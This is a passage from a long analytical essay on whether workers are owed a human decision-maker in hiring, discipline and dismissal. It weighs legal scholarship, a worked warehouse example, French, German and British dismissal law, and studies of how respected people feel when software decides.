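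They connect the right to a notion of dignity that requires respect for what makes each person an individual. Darwall's recognition respect, by contrast, is owed to everyone for the same reason, that they are persons. Their legal model is death penalty law. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider "the character and record of the individual offender".

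A worker could invoke this right without proving that the decision was a mistake. If the warehouse dismissed people by tossing a coin, some of them would deserve it, but the coin would still be an unfit way to decide. A company that took proper care could also make a mistake without violating anyone's right.

Eric Loomis made a similar complaint after a Wisconsin court consulted a risk score and sentenced him to six years in prison. He argued that the score violated his right to an individualized sentence. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, partly because Loomis could have denied or explained the information about him that went into the score. Cen and Raghavan reply that he could hardly have checked the data about other people that the score relied on, and that a score's accuracy on average doesn't show whether it suited him.

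Cen and Raghavan apply the right to be an exception to decisions made by machines and by people whom machines advise. The right doesn't require a human decision, and they would let software decide if it handles uncertainty properly. Whether a human is needed in practice depends on what it takes to find the exceptions.

### Five wrong dismissals in a hundred

Suppose the warehouse employs 100 packers and plans to dismiss anyone its new model predicts will miss more than ten shifts in the coming year. It first tests the model on old records, which show how many shifts people went on to miss. The model flags 15 of the 100. Ten of these did miss more than ten shifts, and five did not. The model correctly clears the other 85, so it is right about 95 of the 100 workers.

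A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But all the errors fall on the 15 people the company would dismiss, so a third of the dismissals would be wrong. Once the company starts using the model, it will stop seeing these errors, because nobody can observe what a dismissed worker's attendance would have been. Cen and Raghavan make the same point about defendants denied bail.

The five have different stories:

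- Marta's record is bad because of the queue at the security gate. To catch this, someone would have to know where the badge reader stands and when the trucks arrive.
- Piotr missed shifts while he nursed his mother, who has since died. He knows this, and perhaps his supervisor does.
- Leila swapped shifts with a colleague, but her supervisor forgot to change the roster. Any of the three could explain.
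- Owen works nights, and the model learned almost entirely from day staff, whose absences follow a different pattern. Knowing Owen would help less than knowing how the developers built the model.
- Victor's record and circumstances look exactly like those of the ten, and he has no explanation to offer. He would simply have turned up more often next year.

Cen and Raghavan separate uncertainty that more information could reduce from uncertainty that nothing could. The mistakes about the first four workers come from missing information, and the mistake about Victor doesn't. (Adding information can also backfire. The more exactly a model describes someone, the fewer similar people it has to learn from.)

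Suppose a human now reviews the model's 15 cases. If she sees only the scores and spares three people on a hunch no better than chance, she will on average rescue one of the five and let off two of the ten, so the number of errors rises from five to six. If she instead calls the gate, talks to the supervisors and hears everyone out, she might rescue Marta, Piotr, Leila and Owen, while one of the ten deceives her with a false story. The number of errors then falls to two. The reviewer is human in both cases, but she reduces errors only in the second, because she gathered more information.

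Some errors are worse than others, but counting them treats them all as equally bad. If wrongly dismissing someone is more than twice as bad as wrongly keeping someone on, even the reviewer with the hunch does some good. But the company would do better to dismiss nobody on this score, because the five wrong dismissals would do more harm than the ten right ones would do good. This is roughly what Cen and Raghavan mean by weighing uncertainty against harm. Their example is a model that predicts at birth who will commit murder. They think that however much data it had about the baby, too much would remain uncertain to justify locking anyone up for life.

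Further inquiry would not help Victor. The objection to dismissing him is that the company would punish him for what people like him did. Cen and Raghavan say something similar about students whom a college judges by the results of earlier students. A rule against dismissing people for things they haven't done yet would protect him. Software can follow that rule, and a human supervisor can break it by dismissing Victor on the grounds of having "seen his type before".

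### Huq's reply

Huq thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from cases like Piotr's about what the law should do. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was corrected only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doubts that a right to a human decision is the answer, and he examines four possible grounds for such a right.

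The first is accuracy. American law doesn't guarantee anyone a correct result, only a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, and even the standard of proof in criminal trials allows some wrongful convictions. So Huq asks whether the system as a whole is flawed and whether people would do better. He thinks software will often make fewer mistakes on tasks that both can perform. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer. If a program's errors fall mainly on one race or sex, Huq considers that a serious equality problem, but people can produce the same pattern with more errors.

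He compares total errors but doesn't consider who bears them. Cen and Raghavan point out that human employers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one recruiter underrates may impress another. If many employers buy the same program, it can reject the same applicant every time. A program that makes fewer errors overall could therefore do more harm to a few people.

Huq's second ground is people's interest in taking part. He doubts that they have much of an interest in participation for its own sake, or that a human decision-maker treats them with more dignity. The official may be a powerful stranger who airs someone's faults and ranks that person in a few minutes, perhaps out of dislike. Some people may also want a human decision-maker because they hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy.

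Taking part can also change the result, as it would for Piotr. Huq objects that reviewers introduce errors as well as correcting them, and cites studies in which probation officers made predictions worse by overriding a scoring tool. He adds that wealth, class and knowledge affect who appeals, so the people who appeal aren't always those with good cases. A reviewer also has no easy way to tell the Catherine Taylors from people with false stories, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. Sparing the wrong person burdens others, who at the warehouse would be the colleagues covering the missed shifts. If the data leave out something important, Huq would rather correct the system for everyone than correct decisions one at a time.

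This last objection holds for Marta but is much weaker for Piotr. Moving the badge reader would help everyone who queues, while a successful appeal would help only Marta. But to correct the system for people like Piotr, the company would have to collect information about illness and death in every packer's family. Letting Piotr explain himself is less intrusive and takes only a conversation.

The third ground is that people may want the decision itself to be reasoned and individual. Huq replies that designers put their reasons into software when they build it, and that officials make many decisions without giving reasons. On individual treatment, he borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Only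 the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing.

Huq accepts that this difference may matter when a decision-maker assigns responsibility for something in the past, partly because punishing people based on probabilities gives them no reason to behave. He thinks it matters less for predictions, which made up most of the state's uses of machine learning. But discipline at work usually concerns the past. A warning based on when Marta badged in is like the friend's belief, while one based on her similarity to other latecomers is like the owner's. Since the badge reader is also a machine, the distinction supports a rule about evidence, not about who decides.

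The fourth ground Huq considers is harm to society. When decisions become easier to make, institutions may make more of them. People may trust software too readily, and large organizations may gain power over individuals. Huq sympathizes with these worries but thinks that individuals acting separately, each exposed to pressure, can't fix an imbalance of power by exercising a personal right. He prefers audits and direct action against concentrated power. He seems right about Marta on her own, but less so where a union can bring many such cases together.

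He concludes that people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets the usual standards of the industry, and complies with norms of due process, privacy and equality. He leaves the details for later work. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. A score is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a two-thirds chance of doing something, two-thirds go on to do it. The warehouse's model could be perfectly calibrated for the 15 people it flagged and still lead to five wrong dismissals. The company would know how unsure to be, but someone would still have to decide whether a two-thirds chance is enough to dismiss a person.

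Huq also limits his defence of machine decisions. He would not let software evaluate employees if nothing measurable tracks how well they do the job, and he excludes decisions with an ethical component. That rules out many contested dismissals, which raise ethical questions such as whether nursing a dying parent excuses missed shifts. The constitutional guarantees he builds on also mostly don't bind private companies, and a company that finds it cheaper to dismiss people wrongly than to investigate won't supply well-calibrated decisions unless the law requires it. Legislators would have to create a right to such decisions, just as they would a right to a human decision.

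### A right to the better decision

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese restates Huq's conclusion as a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. He points out that people waiting years for an overloaded agency may well prefer software, as many already do when dealing with private businesses. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used its system are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. He expects that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

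In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), who teaches employment law, proposes a right to insist on AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. In some circumstances the law would forbid human intervention. She complains that lawmakers expect software to be perfect but hold people to no standard, and wants them to compare the two on performance, reach, opacity, ease of detecting failures, capacity to improve, and liability. Her best example comes from aviation, where planes on autopilot may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically.

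On this view, a packer whose supervisor dislikes her could insist on the points system, which a right to a human decision would not let her do. But everyone agrees what an aircraft's correct height is, and the autopilot's altimeter can measure it to within a few feet. No instrument shows whether a dismissal was deserved, so an employer that compares supervisors with software has to measure something else, such as shifts missed, and the comparison will leave out Piotr's reason for missing them.

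### Which decision is better?

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi reject what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that software should make decisions because humans make them badly. They agree that people are often biased, inconsistent and swayed by irrelevant things. But they deny that this shows that machines are better, because machines decide in a different way rather than in the same way with fewer flaws.

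The main difference, they argue, is that software favors what can be counted. Turning a life into data strips out detail and leaves "the brute facts of what we do without the reasons". People then start to treat the countable part as the whole, as with magazine rankings that reduce a law school to one number. At the warehouse, the points system replaces the question of whether someone's attendance was satisfactory with a count of late arrivals. Even if the company showed that software counts late arrivals more accurately than supervisors do, that would not mean software is better at judging whether attendance was satisfactory.

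This is a good reply to anyone who argues for software just by pointing to bad supervisors. It doesn't establish that supervisors are better, since an employer can just as easily judge supervisors by the wrong measure, and a supervisor with thirty cases to get through will probably look at the number too. So Coglianese and Lobel can still insist on a comparison, but they need to explain what to compare.

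Cox (2026) takes that point further in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, arguing that people who ask for the better decision often wrongly assume they know what "better" means. Even someone who has all the facts may be uncertain about what she ought to do. Suppose a manager knows everything about Piotr, and thinks it 60% likely that the company may fairly dismiss him and 40% likely that dismissing him would be a serious wrong. If she acts on the likelier view, she dismisses him. But if wrongly dismissing him would be ten times as bad as needlessly keeping him, she should keep him, because a 40% chance of the larger wrong outweighs a 60% chance of the smaller one.

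Engineers usually have to set a program's objective in advance. Cox argues that the standard approach of building in one view of what is right ignores how much is at stake if that view is wrong. Engineers could presumably build in the manager's way of weighing things instead, but someone would then have to assign a number to every kind of hardship before hearing about any of them.

Cox's argument doesn't help the defenders of human decisions either. Many of them rely on people being able to state the reasons that actually led to a decision, one of Tasioulas's tests for an explanation. If the manager keeps Piotr and writes that the company's rule does not apply to someone nursing a parent, she gives a reason she thinks is probably wrong. Cox argues that honest judges who respond sensibly to this kind of uncertainty often write opinions with the same gap between stated and actual reasons. If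 so, requiring the real reasons doesn't favor people over software.

### Software that can read an explanation

In 2022, Cen and Raghavan wrote that a judge can take in an unexpected fact, such as that a defendant has children to support, while most if not all data-driven rules accept only the inputs their developers chose. Much software no longer has this limit. A current language model could check Piotr's account against his absences and Normandin's emails against his calls to support, and it could question the colleague who swapped shifts with Leila. These abilities greatly weaken the claim that software can't take account of what is particular to someone.

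*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about agencies that decide disability benefits or immigration status, argues that AI could make first decisions more accurate and consistent, explain refusals in words people understand, and make appeals easier. It also suggests that one or a few central systems would be easier to test and correct than a large human staff. That is plausible, but central systems would also repeat any error in every case, which worries Cen and Raghavan.

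According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), small changes in the wording of a request can lead a language model to very different outcomes, and people who understand AI may gain an unfair advantage over those who don't. Two packers who give free-form accounts of the same events could get different answers because one of them writes better. Supervisors also respond to eloquence, but a company can test a model by submitting the same story in twenty versions and seeing how often the answer changes. It can't do that with a supervisor, who would recognize the story. The same paper treats appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

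Language models also don't solve the problem of the Elizabeth Taylors. Anyone can claim to have nursed a dying parent and can now get software to write the claim well. A model can ask for documents, but a supervisor who covered for Piotr that winter doesn't need them. That advantage comes from having been there, so a reviewer in a distant support center lacks it too. Having been there matters most when the worker doesn't know what went wrong. Marta may never think to mention the gate, but a supervisor who has stood in the queue might think of it.

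A language model also needs permission to act on what it reads. If the company tells it to excuse five days' absence for a bereavement and nothing else, Piotr will still lose his job. If the company lets it weigh hardships, software is making the kind of ethical judgment that Huq set aside. A cautious employer might let the model record employees' accounts, check them and correct plain errors like Leila's, and send cases like Piotr's to a manager. The manager would then decide only the few of the fifteen cases in which the facts are clear but the rule doesn't settle what to do.

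## Do hiring, discipline and dismissal need the same answer?

Sending cases like Piotr's to a manager is practical because there are few of them. An employer that rejects 460 of 500 applicants can't give each rejection the same attention without spending more, and the applicants may have a weaker complaint than Piotr. Four features of these decisions affect the strength of a person's claim to a human decision-maker.

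| | Hiring | Discipline | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing relationship | Usually none | Yes | Yes, and the decision ends it |
| What the person can lose | A chance of a job | Job security, sometimes pay | The job and its income |
| Number of cases | Often hundreds for one post | Many, mostly minor | Few, except on large platforms |
| Disputed facts | Rarely | Often | Often, except in layoffs |

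A relationship matters partly because someone at work may know things the records leave out. Piotr's supervisor covered for him while his mother was dying. Nobody at the warehouse knows anything like that about a stranger who applies for a job, so a recruiter and a program both start with only the résumé. Employees who apply for a promotion are in a better position because people at work know them.

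When software rejects an applicant who had an average chance among 500, that person loses a 0.2% chance of the job, while a dismissed packer loses the job itself. But the applicant's losses can add up when many employers use the same program. Someone with a 0.2% chance at each of 100 jobs has about an 18% chance of at least one offer if the employers judge independently. If all 100 use the same program and it rates that person badly, the chance falls to almost nothing.

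Reading 500 applications at three minutes each takes 25 hours. Reading 50,000 takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. Considering dismissals takes much less time in total. Even with Foodinho's 6,369 deactivations in 2022, about four full-time staff could have spent an hour on each. Discipline is in between, since thirty warnings at an hour each would take most of a supervisor's week.

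Workers whom an employer accuses of something usually know whether it happened, and often why. Applicants rarely have an accusation to rebut, because the recruiter just prefers somebody else, and they don't know who the others were. Hiring software may still make a mistake, such as misreading a date and concluding that a nurse's license has expired. The nurse then needs a quick way to correct the date, which a person or a program could provide.

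### The hearing before dismissal

Labor law gave accused workers a hearing long before employers had software that could dismiss them. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labor, adopted Convention 158 on dismissal in 1982. Under Article 7, an employer may not dismiss a worker over conduct or performance without first giving the worker a chance to answer the allegations, unless the employer cannot reasonably be expected to do so. Article 8 adds a right of appeal to an impartial body, such as a court. In an accompanying recommendation, the ILO called for workers to have someone help with their defense, and for a written warning before dismissal when the misconduct would justify dismissal only if repeated.

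The convention binds only countries that ratify it, but courts elsewhere have used it. ITCILO, the ILO's training center, describes a Belgian worker whose employer accused him of errors and dismissed him without a hearing. Belgian law required no hearing and Belgium had not ratified the convention, but in 1992 the Brussels Labor Court used Article 7 to recognize a right to a hearing. ITCILO also reports a 2001 ruling in which a court in Trinidad and Tobago treated the hearing as a matter of natural justice, the common-law principle that people may defend themselves before they lose something important.

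Article 7 doesn't cover workers who lose their jobs because a plant closes. They may lose as much as someone dismissed for lateness, but nobody has accused them of anything. The right to a hearing therefore depends on the accusation, not the size of the loss. This fits the view that people are owed a chance to correct and answer what others say about them. It fits less well with Susienka's view that the seriousness of the loss is itself a reason for a person to face the decision.

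### France

A French employer that is considering dismissal must invite the worker to an interview "before any decision", at least five working days ahead. At the interview, the employer gives its reasons and hears the worker's explanations, and the worker may bring a colleague. The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, set out these rules in a case where an employee argued that employers should first have to tell workers they may stay silent. France's constitutional court rejected that argument in September 2025. According to the law firm CMS's commentary, *Le droit de se taire n’a pas à être notifié au salarié*, the court held that neither dismissal for personal reasons nor an employer's disciplinary sanction is a punishment in the constitutional sense. French law therefore gives workers a hearing without treating the employer as a criminal judge, which is a reason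 for caution about arguments on dismissal and discipline that start from criminal sentencing.

The rules name only "the employer", which may be a company, but they assume a conversation, which software probably could not have held when legislators wrote them. A language model now could. Interviewing workers before the decision may protect them more than having a person conduct the interview. If software has already settled the matter, nothing the worker tells a manager can change the outcome. Even after a proper interview, the employer may still dismiss the worker. The Cour de cassation (2016), France's highest court for labor disputes, also rejected a worker's argument that Article 7 required the employer to list its complaints in the invitation.

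The exceptions follow the same pattern as the convention. Baccot and Perrier (2019), in a French government guide, note that employers with staff representatives can skip the interview when they dismiss at least ten people within 30 days for economic reasons. Employers can also skip it for a warning that has no effect, now or later, on the worker's presence in the company, job, career or pay. Marta's warning leaves her one late arrival from dismissal, so she could argue that it affects her presence in the company and that she should have had an interview.

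### Germany

German employers must give notice of dismissal on paper, signed by an authorized person. Initials, emails and WhatsApp messages are not enough, according to Kliemt.blog (2019), an employment law firm's blog, which explains the rule partly as a protection against haste. The email that ended Stephen Normandin's work could not have dismissed a German employee. But the rule doesn't require the signer to judge the case, so a manager who signs thirty notices drafted by software complies with it. Littler, another employment law firm, reports a 2024 ruling that even the signature may be unnecessary in some cross-border cases.

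Kliemt.blog also describes a 1985 case in which an employer gave an employee notice in the hospital, just before an operation after a serious accident at work. The regional labor court in Bremen held that the notice was contrary to good faith and had no effect. The timing was cruel whoever made the decision, and having a human decide did not prevent it.

The works council, which employees elect to represent them, offers more protection. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer that has a works council must consult it before every dismissal and give reasons, or the notice is void. The council has a week to object, or three days if the dismissal is immediate, and should speak to the employee where necessary. It can object, for example, that the company could move the employee to another job. If it objects on such grounds and the employee sues, the company must normally keep the employee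 at work until the courts decide. Under a rule like that, Normandin would have kept his income from Flex during the 26 days of his appeal.

*Mitbestimmung in personellen Angelegenheiten III*, a teaching paper from Universität Göttingen, explains that the consultation lets the works council influence the employer's decision and prevent avoidable dismissals, so it only makes sense while the decision is still open. The consultation involves people on the worker's side, but a company could meet its duty to consult even if software had proposed the dismissal.

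An employee's own right to a hearing is narrower in Germany than in France. In notes for a student competition, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2020), Germany's federal labor court, cited its own 2009 ruling that an employer need not hear employees before dismissing them for something they did. But an employer acting on a suspicion must give the employee a chance to rebut it, according to Haufe's *Verdachtskündigung nach Anhörung des Arbeitnehmers*, a summary of a 2002 ruling by the same court. The employer may not just confront the employee with an unsupported judgment or hold back essential findings. Telling a courier that "our system rates you as a fraud risk" would presumably break both rules.

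According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (1994), an employer has to tell the works council only about the circumstances that the employer itself considers decisive. If the warehouse knows only that a model gave Marta a bad score, it can honestly tell the council so. It would then have to convince a labor court that the score justified dismissing her.

Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Die Letztentscheidung muss zwingend ein Mensch treffen* (2026) interviews a lawyer who advises employers and one who represents works councils. Both say that German employers may not leave a dismissal to AI alone, but they base this on Article 22 of the GDPR, not on the older law of dismissal. This matters because the older rules require a signature, a consultation and sometimes a hearing, but do not quite require that a person decide.

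### Britain

Philippa Collins, writing on the UK Labour Law Blog in 2021, argues that British unfair dismissal law rules out fully automated dismissal. An employer must show a tribunal its principal reason for the dismissal, such as misconduct, which is hard if the employer bought a model it can't explain. The tribunal then asks whether the employer genuinely believed the misconduct happened and had reasonable grounds for that belief after a proper investigation.

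Collins argues that data can only start that investigation. Someone has to check whether the data are biased and whether the employee could have prevented the problem. Neddra Lira, the Flex driver in Texas, sometimes queued for an hour to collect her packages and so started her route late, much as Marta did at the gate. A worker must also have a chance to answer the evidence, and Collins thinks a person must hear that answer and decide whether to follow the software's recommendation.

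Collins's claim that automated processes are ill-suited to personal circumstances predates current language models and is weaker now. Her argument from appeals is stronger. A code of practice from ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, lets employees appeal formal decisions to an impartial person, such as a different manager. Tribunals excuse an employer for not offering an appeal only in exceptional cases where it would have been futile. Collins accepts that employers may automate notifications, warnings and chances to improve. So British law most clearly requires a person at the appeal stage, and that requirement doesn't prevent software from making the initial decision.

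The main gap is in whom the law protects. Only employees can claim unfair dismissal, and in 2021 they generally needed two years' service first. Collins points out that software most often ends the work of casual and platform workers, who will struggle to show that they are employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive extends its rules on algorithmic management to platform workers who are not employees. In Germany, employers need a justified reason for dismissal only if they have more than ten staff and the employee has worked there for more than six months, according to GTAI's *Termination of Employment*, a guide from the federal agency for foreign investors.

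### When the employer needs no reason

In every American state except Montana, employment is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none, except reasons the law forbids, such as race or union activity. Marta's supervisor could dismiss her because he dislikes her laugh, so it is hard to see what she gains from a rule that only a person may dismiss her.

At-will employment also makes such a rule difficult to enforce. Meaningful human intervention requires someone to consider the case, which means comparing it with some standard. A French or British manager can ask whether the misconduct happened and whether it is serious enough to justify dismissal. An at-will manager doesn't have to find anything in particular, so the dismissal is lawful whether the manager reads the whole file or presses "approve" after two seconds. A court could check that a person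 pressed the button and perhaps how long it took, but it would have no test for whether that person had thought properly about Marta.

The usual defense of at-will employment is that workers can also leave without giving a reason. Bhargava and Assadi suggest that this defense weakens when employers know much more about the job than applicants do, which may happen more often if software replaces interviews. Dismissal also tends to hurt the worker more than the employer, since the warehouse can replace Marta within days, while she may be out of work for months.

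A human decision still has some value without a duty to give reasons. Most managers don't want to lose good workers, and many find dismissing people unpleasant, so making them do it themselves slows dismissals down. Small German firms can dismiss staff without a justified reason, but someone still has to sign the letter. The emails that ended Ibrahim Diallo's work would not have ended an employee's job there, because nobody at his company wanted to sign such a letter. The signature requirement would not have helped a worker whose boss wanted to be rid of him.

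Under at-will employment, a human decision-maker protects workers from accidents but not from malice or indifference. Workers would gain more from a right to a good reason, which American unions often win in their contracts. That right would also make a requirement for a human decision-maker enforceable, because the manager would have to decide whether there was a good reason.

### Choosing one's colleagues

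Bhargava and Assadi argue that interviews preserve the value of a choice that expresses the judgment and tastes of the people making it. Their case for human hiring doesn't depend on people being good at it. They accept that interviews explain at most 10% of the variation in job performance. They also cite a study of applicants interviewed by Yale's medical school, which accepted 24 of them and rejected 27. All of them went to other medical schools, and the researchers found no significant link between Yale's decisions and how well the students did.

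The value of expressing oneself by choosing colleagues belongs to the people who choose. If software would have picked a better candidate, that candidate loses the job so that future colleagues can express themselves. Sometimes those colleagues express a preference for people like themselves. Bhargava and Assadi cite research on elite professional firms, where employers often looked for candidates who shared their leisure pursuits and manner of presenting themselves. A candidate rejected for their hobbies would hardly feel more respected because a person made the choice.

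German law also involves people in hiring mainly to protect existing staff. In companies with more than twenty employees, the works council must consent to each recruitment. Its listed grounds for refusing include harm to current employees and failure to advertise the post internally. It may also object to a breach of the law, which could help an outsider, but none of the listed grounds requires anyone to have read every application.

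Applicants do benefit from meeting a person. Bhargava and Assadi note that an interview lets candidates learn about their prospective colleagues and the workplace culture, which helps them decide whether to accept. But some employers interview without a human interviewer, having applicants record answers for software to assess. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice in a field experiment.

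### The application nobody would have read

Like Fritts and Cabrera, Bhargava and Assadi suggest that software could do the initial screening, but this would not help the 460 applicants it rejects. They say scholars have neglected the ethics of accepting applications that nobody will ever consider.

Employers ignored applications even before they had software. Suppose a recruiter has time to read 40 of the 500 applications. Without software, she might read the first 40 to arrive and discard the rest. Daniel is one of the strongest candidates, but he applies on the last day, so she discards his application without assessing it. If software ranks all 500 and puts strong candidates in the top 40 half of the time, he has an even chance of reaching the recruiter.

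This argument depends on the recruiter's time being limited. An employer with 500 applications can find 25 hours to read them, and probably should if the job is worth having. With 50,000 applications, a duty to have a person read each one might lead the employer to close the advertisement after a day or recruit through acquaintances. Either would exclude more people than it helped. The argument also depends on the software being reasonably good. If it marks Daniel down for a gap in his résumé every time he applies, he would do better with recruiters who stop reading after 40 applications, since he could apply early.

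An opt-out is less useful in hiring than it looks. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes applicants who choose between a human and an AI interviewer based on which they expect to make them look stronger. The employer can therefore infer something about applicants from their choice, and those who ask for a person may be at a disadvantage even if the employer has promised to treat both groups alike.

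### The strongest claim

The case for a human decision-maker is strongest for dismissal. The worker already has a relationship with the employer and stands to lose an income, and an hour of someone's time is a small burden by comparison. In dismissals for misconduct, the worker often knows something that isn't in the records. If a language model could assess that explanation as well as a manager could, the case would depend more on Susienka's argument about bearing the weight of the decision and would be more open to dispute.

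Rejected outside applicants have a weaker claim to a human decision-maker. They do have a strong claim to be judged by criteria the employer has tested, to know that software is screening them, and to correct false information. Applicants invited to a final interview have a stronger claim to a human decision-maker, because there are few enough of them for someone to consider each one properly.

The answer for discipline can follow from the answer for dismissal. An automatic reminder about lateness does little harm if it has no further consequences, but a warning that counts toward dismissal should not count until a person has heard any objection to it. Otherwise the dismissal hearing can come too late to help. Suppose Marta is late once more, this time because she overslept. Her manager gives her a careful hearing about that morning and correctly finds that she was late. Unless he can also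 reopen the earlier warning, he will dismiss her because of four mornings she spent in a queue, which nobody asked her about.

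## Do people feel more respected when a human decides?

Researchers usually test whether people feel more respected when a human decides by describing a decision to participants, telling some that a manager made it and others that software did, and comparing their answers. In these imagined cases, people mostly favor the manager. The preference shrank or reversed in the few studies where people had something real at stake. None of those studies involved someone losing an ordinary job, so there is least evidence about dismissal, which is also the decision with the strongest claim to a human decision-maker.

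### The early studies

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people to talk through 15 invented cases each at their laboratory in Britain. In one case, software had refused someone a loan, and in another it had turned down an employee for promotion. The title quotes a participant who complained that statistics about other people ignored the ability of the man being judged. Another participant said sarcastically that the refused promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee", and others disliked having nobody to negotiate with.

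In the study by Binns and colleagues, software made every decision and every outcome was bad for the person affected, so the study can't show whether people would have responded better to a manager. The researchers also dropped their questions about respectful treatment, since people in early tests found them hard to interpret, partly because the questions seemed to suit a person rather than a computer. Two online follow-ups, with 325 and 65 participants, compared ways of explaining a decision, not kinds of decision-maker.

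In September 2016, Lee gave 228 Americans a short story in which either a manager or an algorithm made a decision about a worker, and asked them to rate its fairness from 1 to 7 (*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, 2018). For assigning maintenance tasks in a factory, the manager scored 6.21 and the algorithm 5.90, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was much larger for tasks that seemed to need human judgment. The manager scored 5.78 and the algorithm 4.20 for choosing which job applicants to interview, and 6.11 and 3.39 for evaluating a call center worker.

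Lee had expected the opposite for hiring and evaluation because she thought people would see the algorithm as less biased. Participants said that a program would look for keywords and miss whatever is hard to quantify. They also gave the manager credit because deciding was his job. But having a human decide didn't make up for a decision people disliked. A manager who called in a café worker with a few hours' notice scored 3.96, lower than the algorithm that chose among applicants.

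Only about 30 people read each version of each story, and they were judging what happened to a stranger. In the hiring story, they didn't learn whether the applicant got an interview. Their ideas about algorithms also dated from 2016. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) found similar beliefs in workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States at the end of 2019. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, reported that participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks and largely incapable of morally complex judgments. Participants wanted "negotiability", the chance to get around formal criteria. Someone who raised that concern about AI in 2019 might not raise it about today's language models.

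### Good news and bad news

Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, asked North American workers directly about dignity and varied both the decision-maker and the result. Participants imagined working for an invented company that had collected data on their work. Either "your manager" or "an AI algorithm" analyzed the data and decided for or against them on hiring, training, a bonus, work allocation, promotion or dismissal. Each participant read up to three of the 24 possible stories. The researchers excluded 192 people who failed attention checks, leaving 446.

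Participants rated how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect, whether it had treated them like an object, and how much they trusted it. These are the average scores, on scales from 1 to 5:

| | Manager, good news | Software, good news | Manager, bad news | Software, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity and respect | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Felt like an object | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
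| Trust | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.72 |

In the first two rows, participants who got bad news felt about equally respected whether a manager or software had made the decision, since the gap of 0.14 is too small to distinguish from chance. But they felt noticeably more like an object when software made it. That gap is 0.57, more than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). People felt more like objects when software decided in their favor than when a manager decided against them.

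Being turned down by a manager does little to make people feel respected, but it does make them feel somewhat less like a thing. Either answer could reasonably count as felt dignity. Supporters of human decision-makers will cite the second row and skeptics the first, and the questionnaire gives no reason to prefer either.

In the first row, the human advantage is four times as large for good news as for bad. This weakens the case for a right to a human decision, because the people who might invoke that right have mostly had bad news.

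The result influenced participants' judgment, even though everyone read about the same kinds of records. Praise for relevant, data-driven criteria made up about 26% of the points people raised after good news, compared with 13% after bad news. Complaints that the data were wrong or incomplete rose from 5% of points after good news to 12% after bad news. People turned down by a manager complained about the lack of an explanation more often than people turned down by software, so they seem to have expected more of a manager.

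Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also found that self-interest affects how fair people think an algorithm is. They told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, that the site was trying out an algorithm to award a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. They then told each worker, at random, that they had passed or failed. Being told they had passed raised workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness more than being told that it was equally accurate for different demographic groups.

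Studies disagree about whether people react better or worse to an unfavorable decision when software makes it. Choi and Chao (2021) reported in a conference poster, *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, that people responded better to AI than to a human after an unfavorable decision, because they thought AI was fairer, and worse after a favorable one, because AI seemed less sociable. Six later experiments with 2,794 participants in total also found that people thought AI was fairer than a human after an unfavorable decision and reacted less negatively. But HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments on promotions and performance reviews, with nearly 700 participants, in which people felt less committed to their employer, were keener to leave and had stronger retaliatory feelings when AI made the decision.

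These results may differ because people believe both that software has no favorites and that it can't understand their circumstances. Participants in the Bankins experiment expressed both beliefs. A worker who lost a promotion to the boss's friend last year will probably think first of favoritism, while Marta, who spent four mornings in a queue that the badge reader couldn't detect, would think first of her circumstances. An experimenter might unintentionally tip people toward one belief by mentioning objective sales figures or a sick child in a story.

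Studies also disagree about whether the kind of decision matters. Lee found that people judged software less favourably than humans only on tasks that seemed to need human judgment, whereas Bankins and colleagues found no significant differences between their six personnel decisions, including dismissal, where one might expect the strongest feelings. But each of their 24 stories had only about 44 responses, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants also only read about being dismissed, which is not much like experiencing it.

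### A boss can be spiteful

One laboratory experiment came closer because people were actually fired. Participants did paid tasks in pairs, and either a human boss or an algorithm dismissed one worker from each pair. The researchers measured the dismissed workers' reactions with questionnaires and performance measures. Across a broad range of tasks, the workers reacted more negatively when a human fired them. Spitefulness made this reaction stronger.

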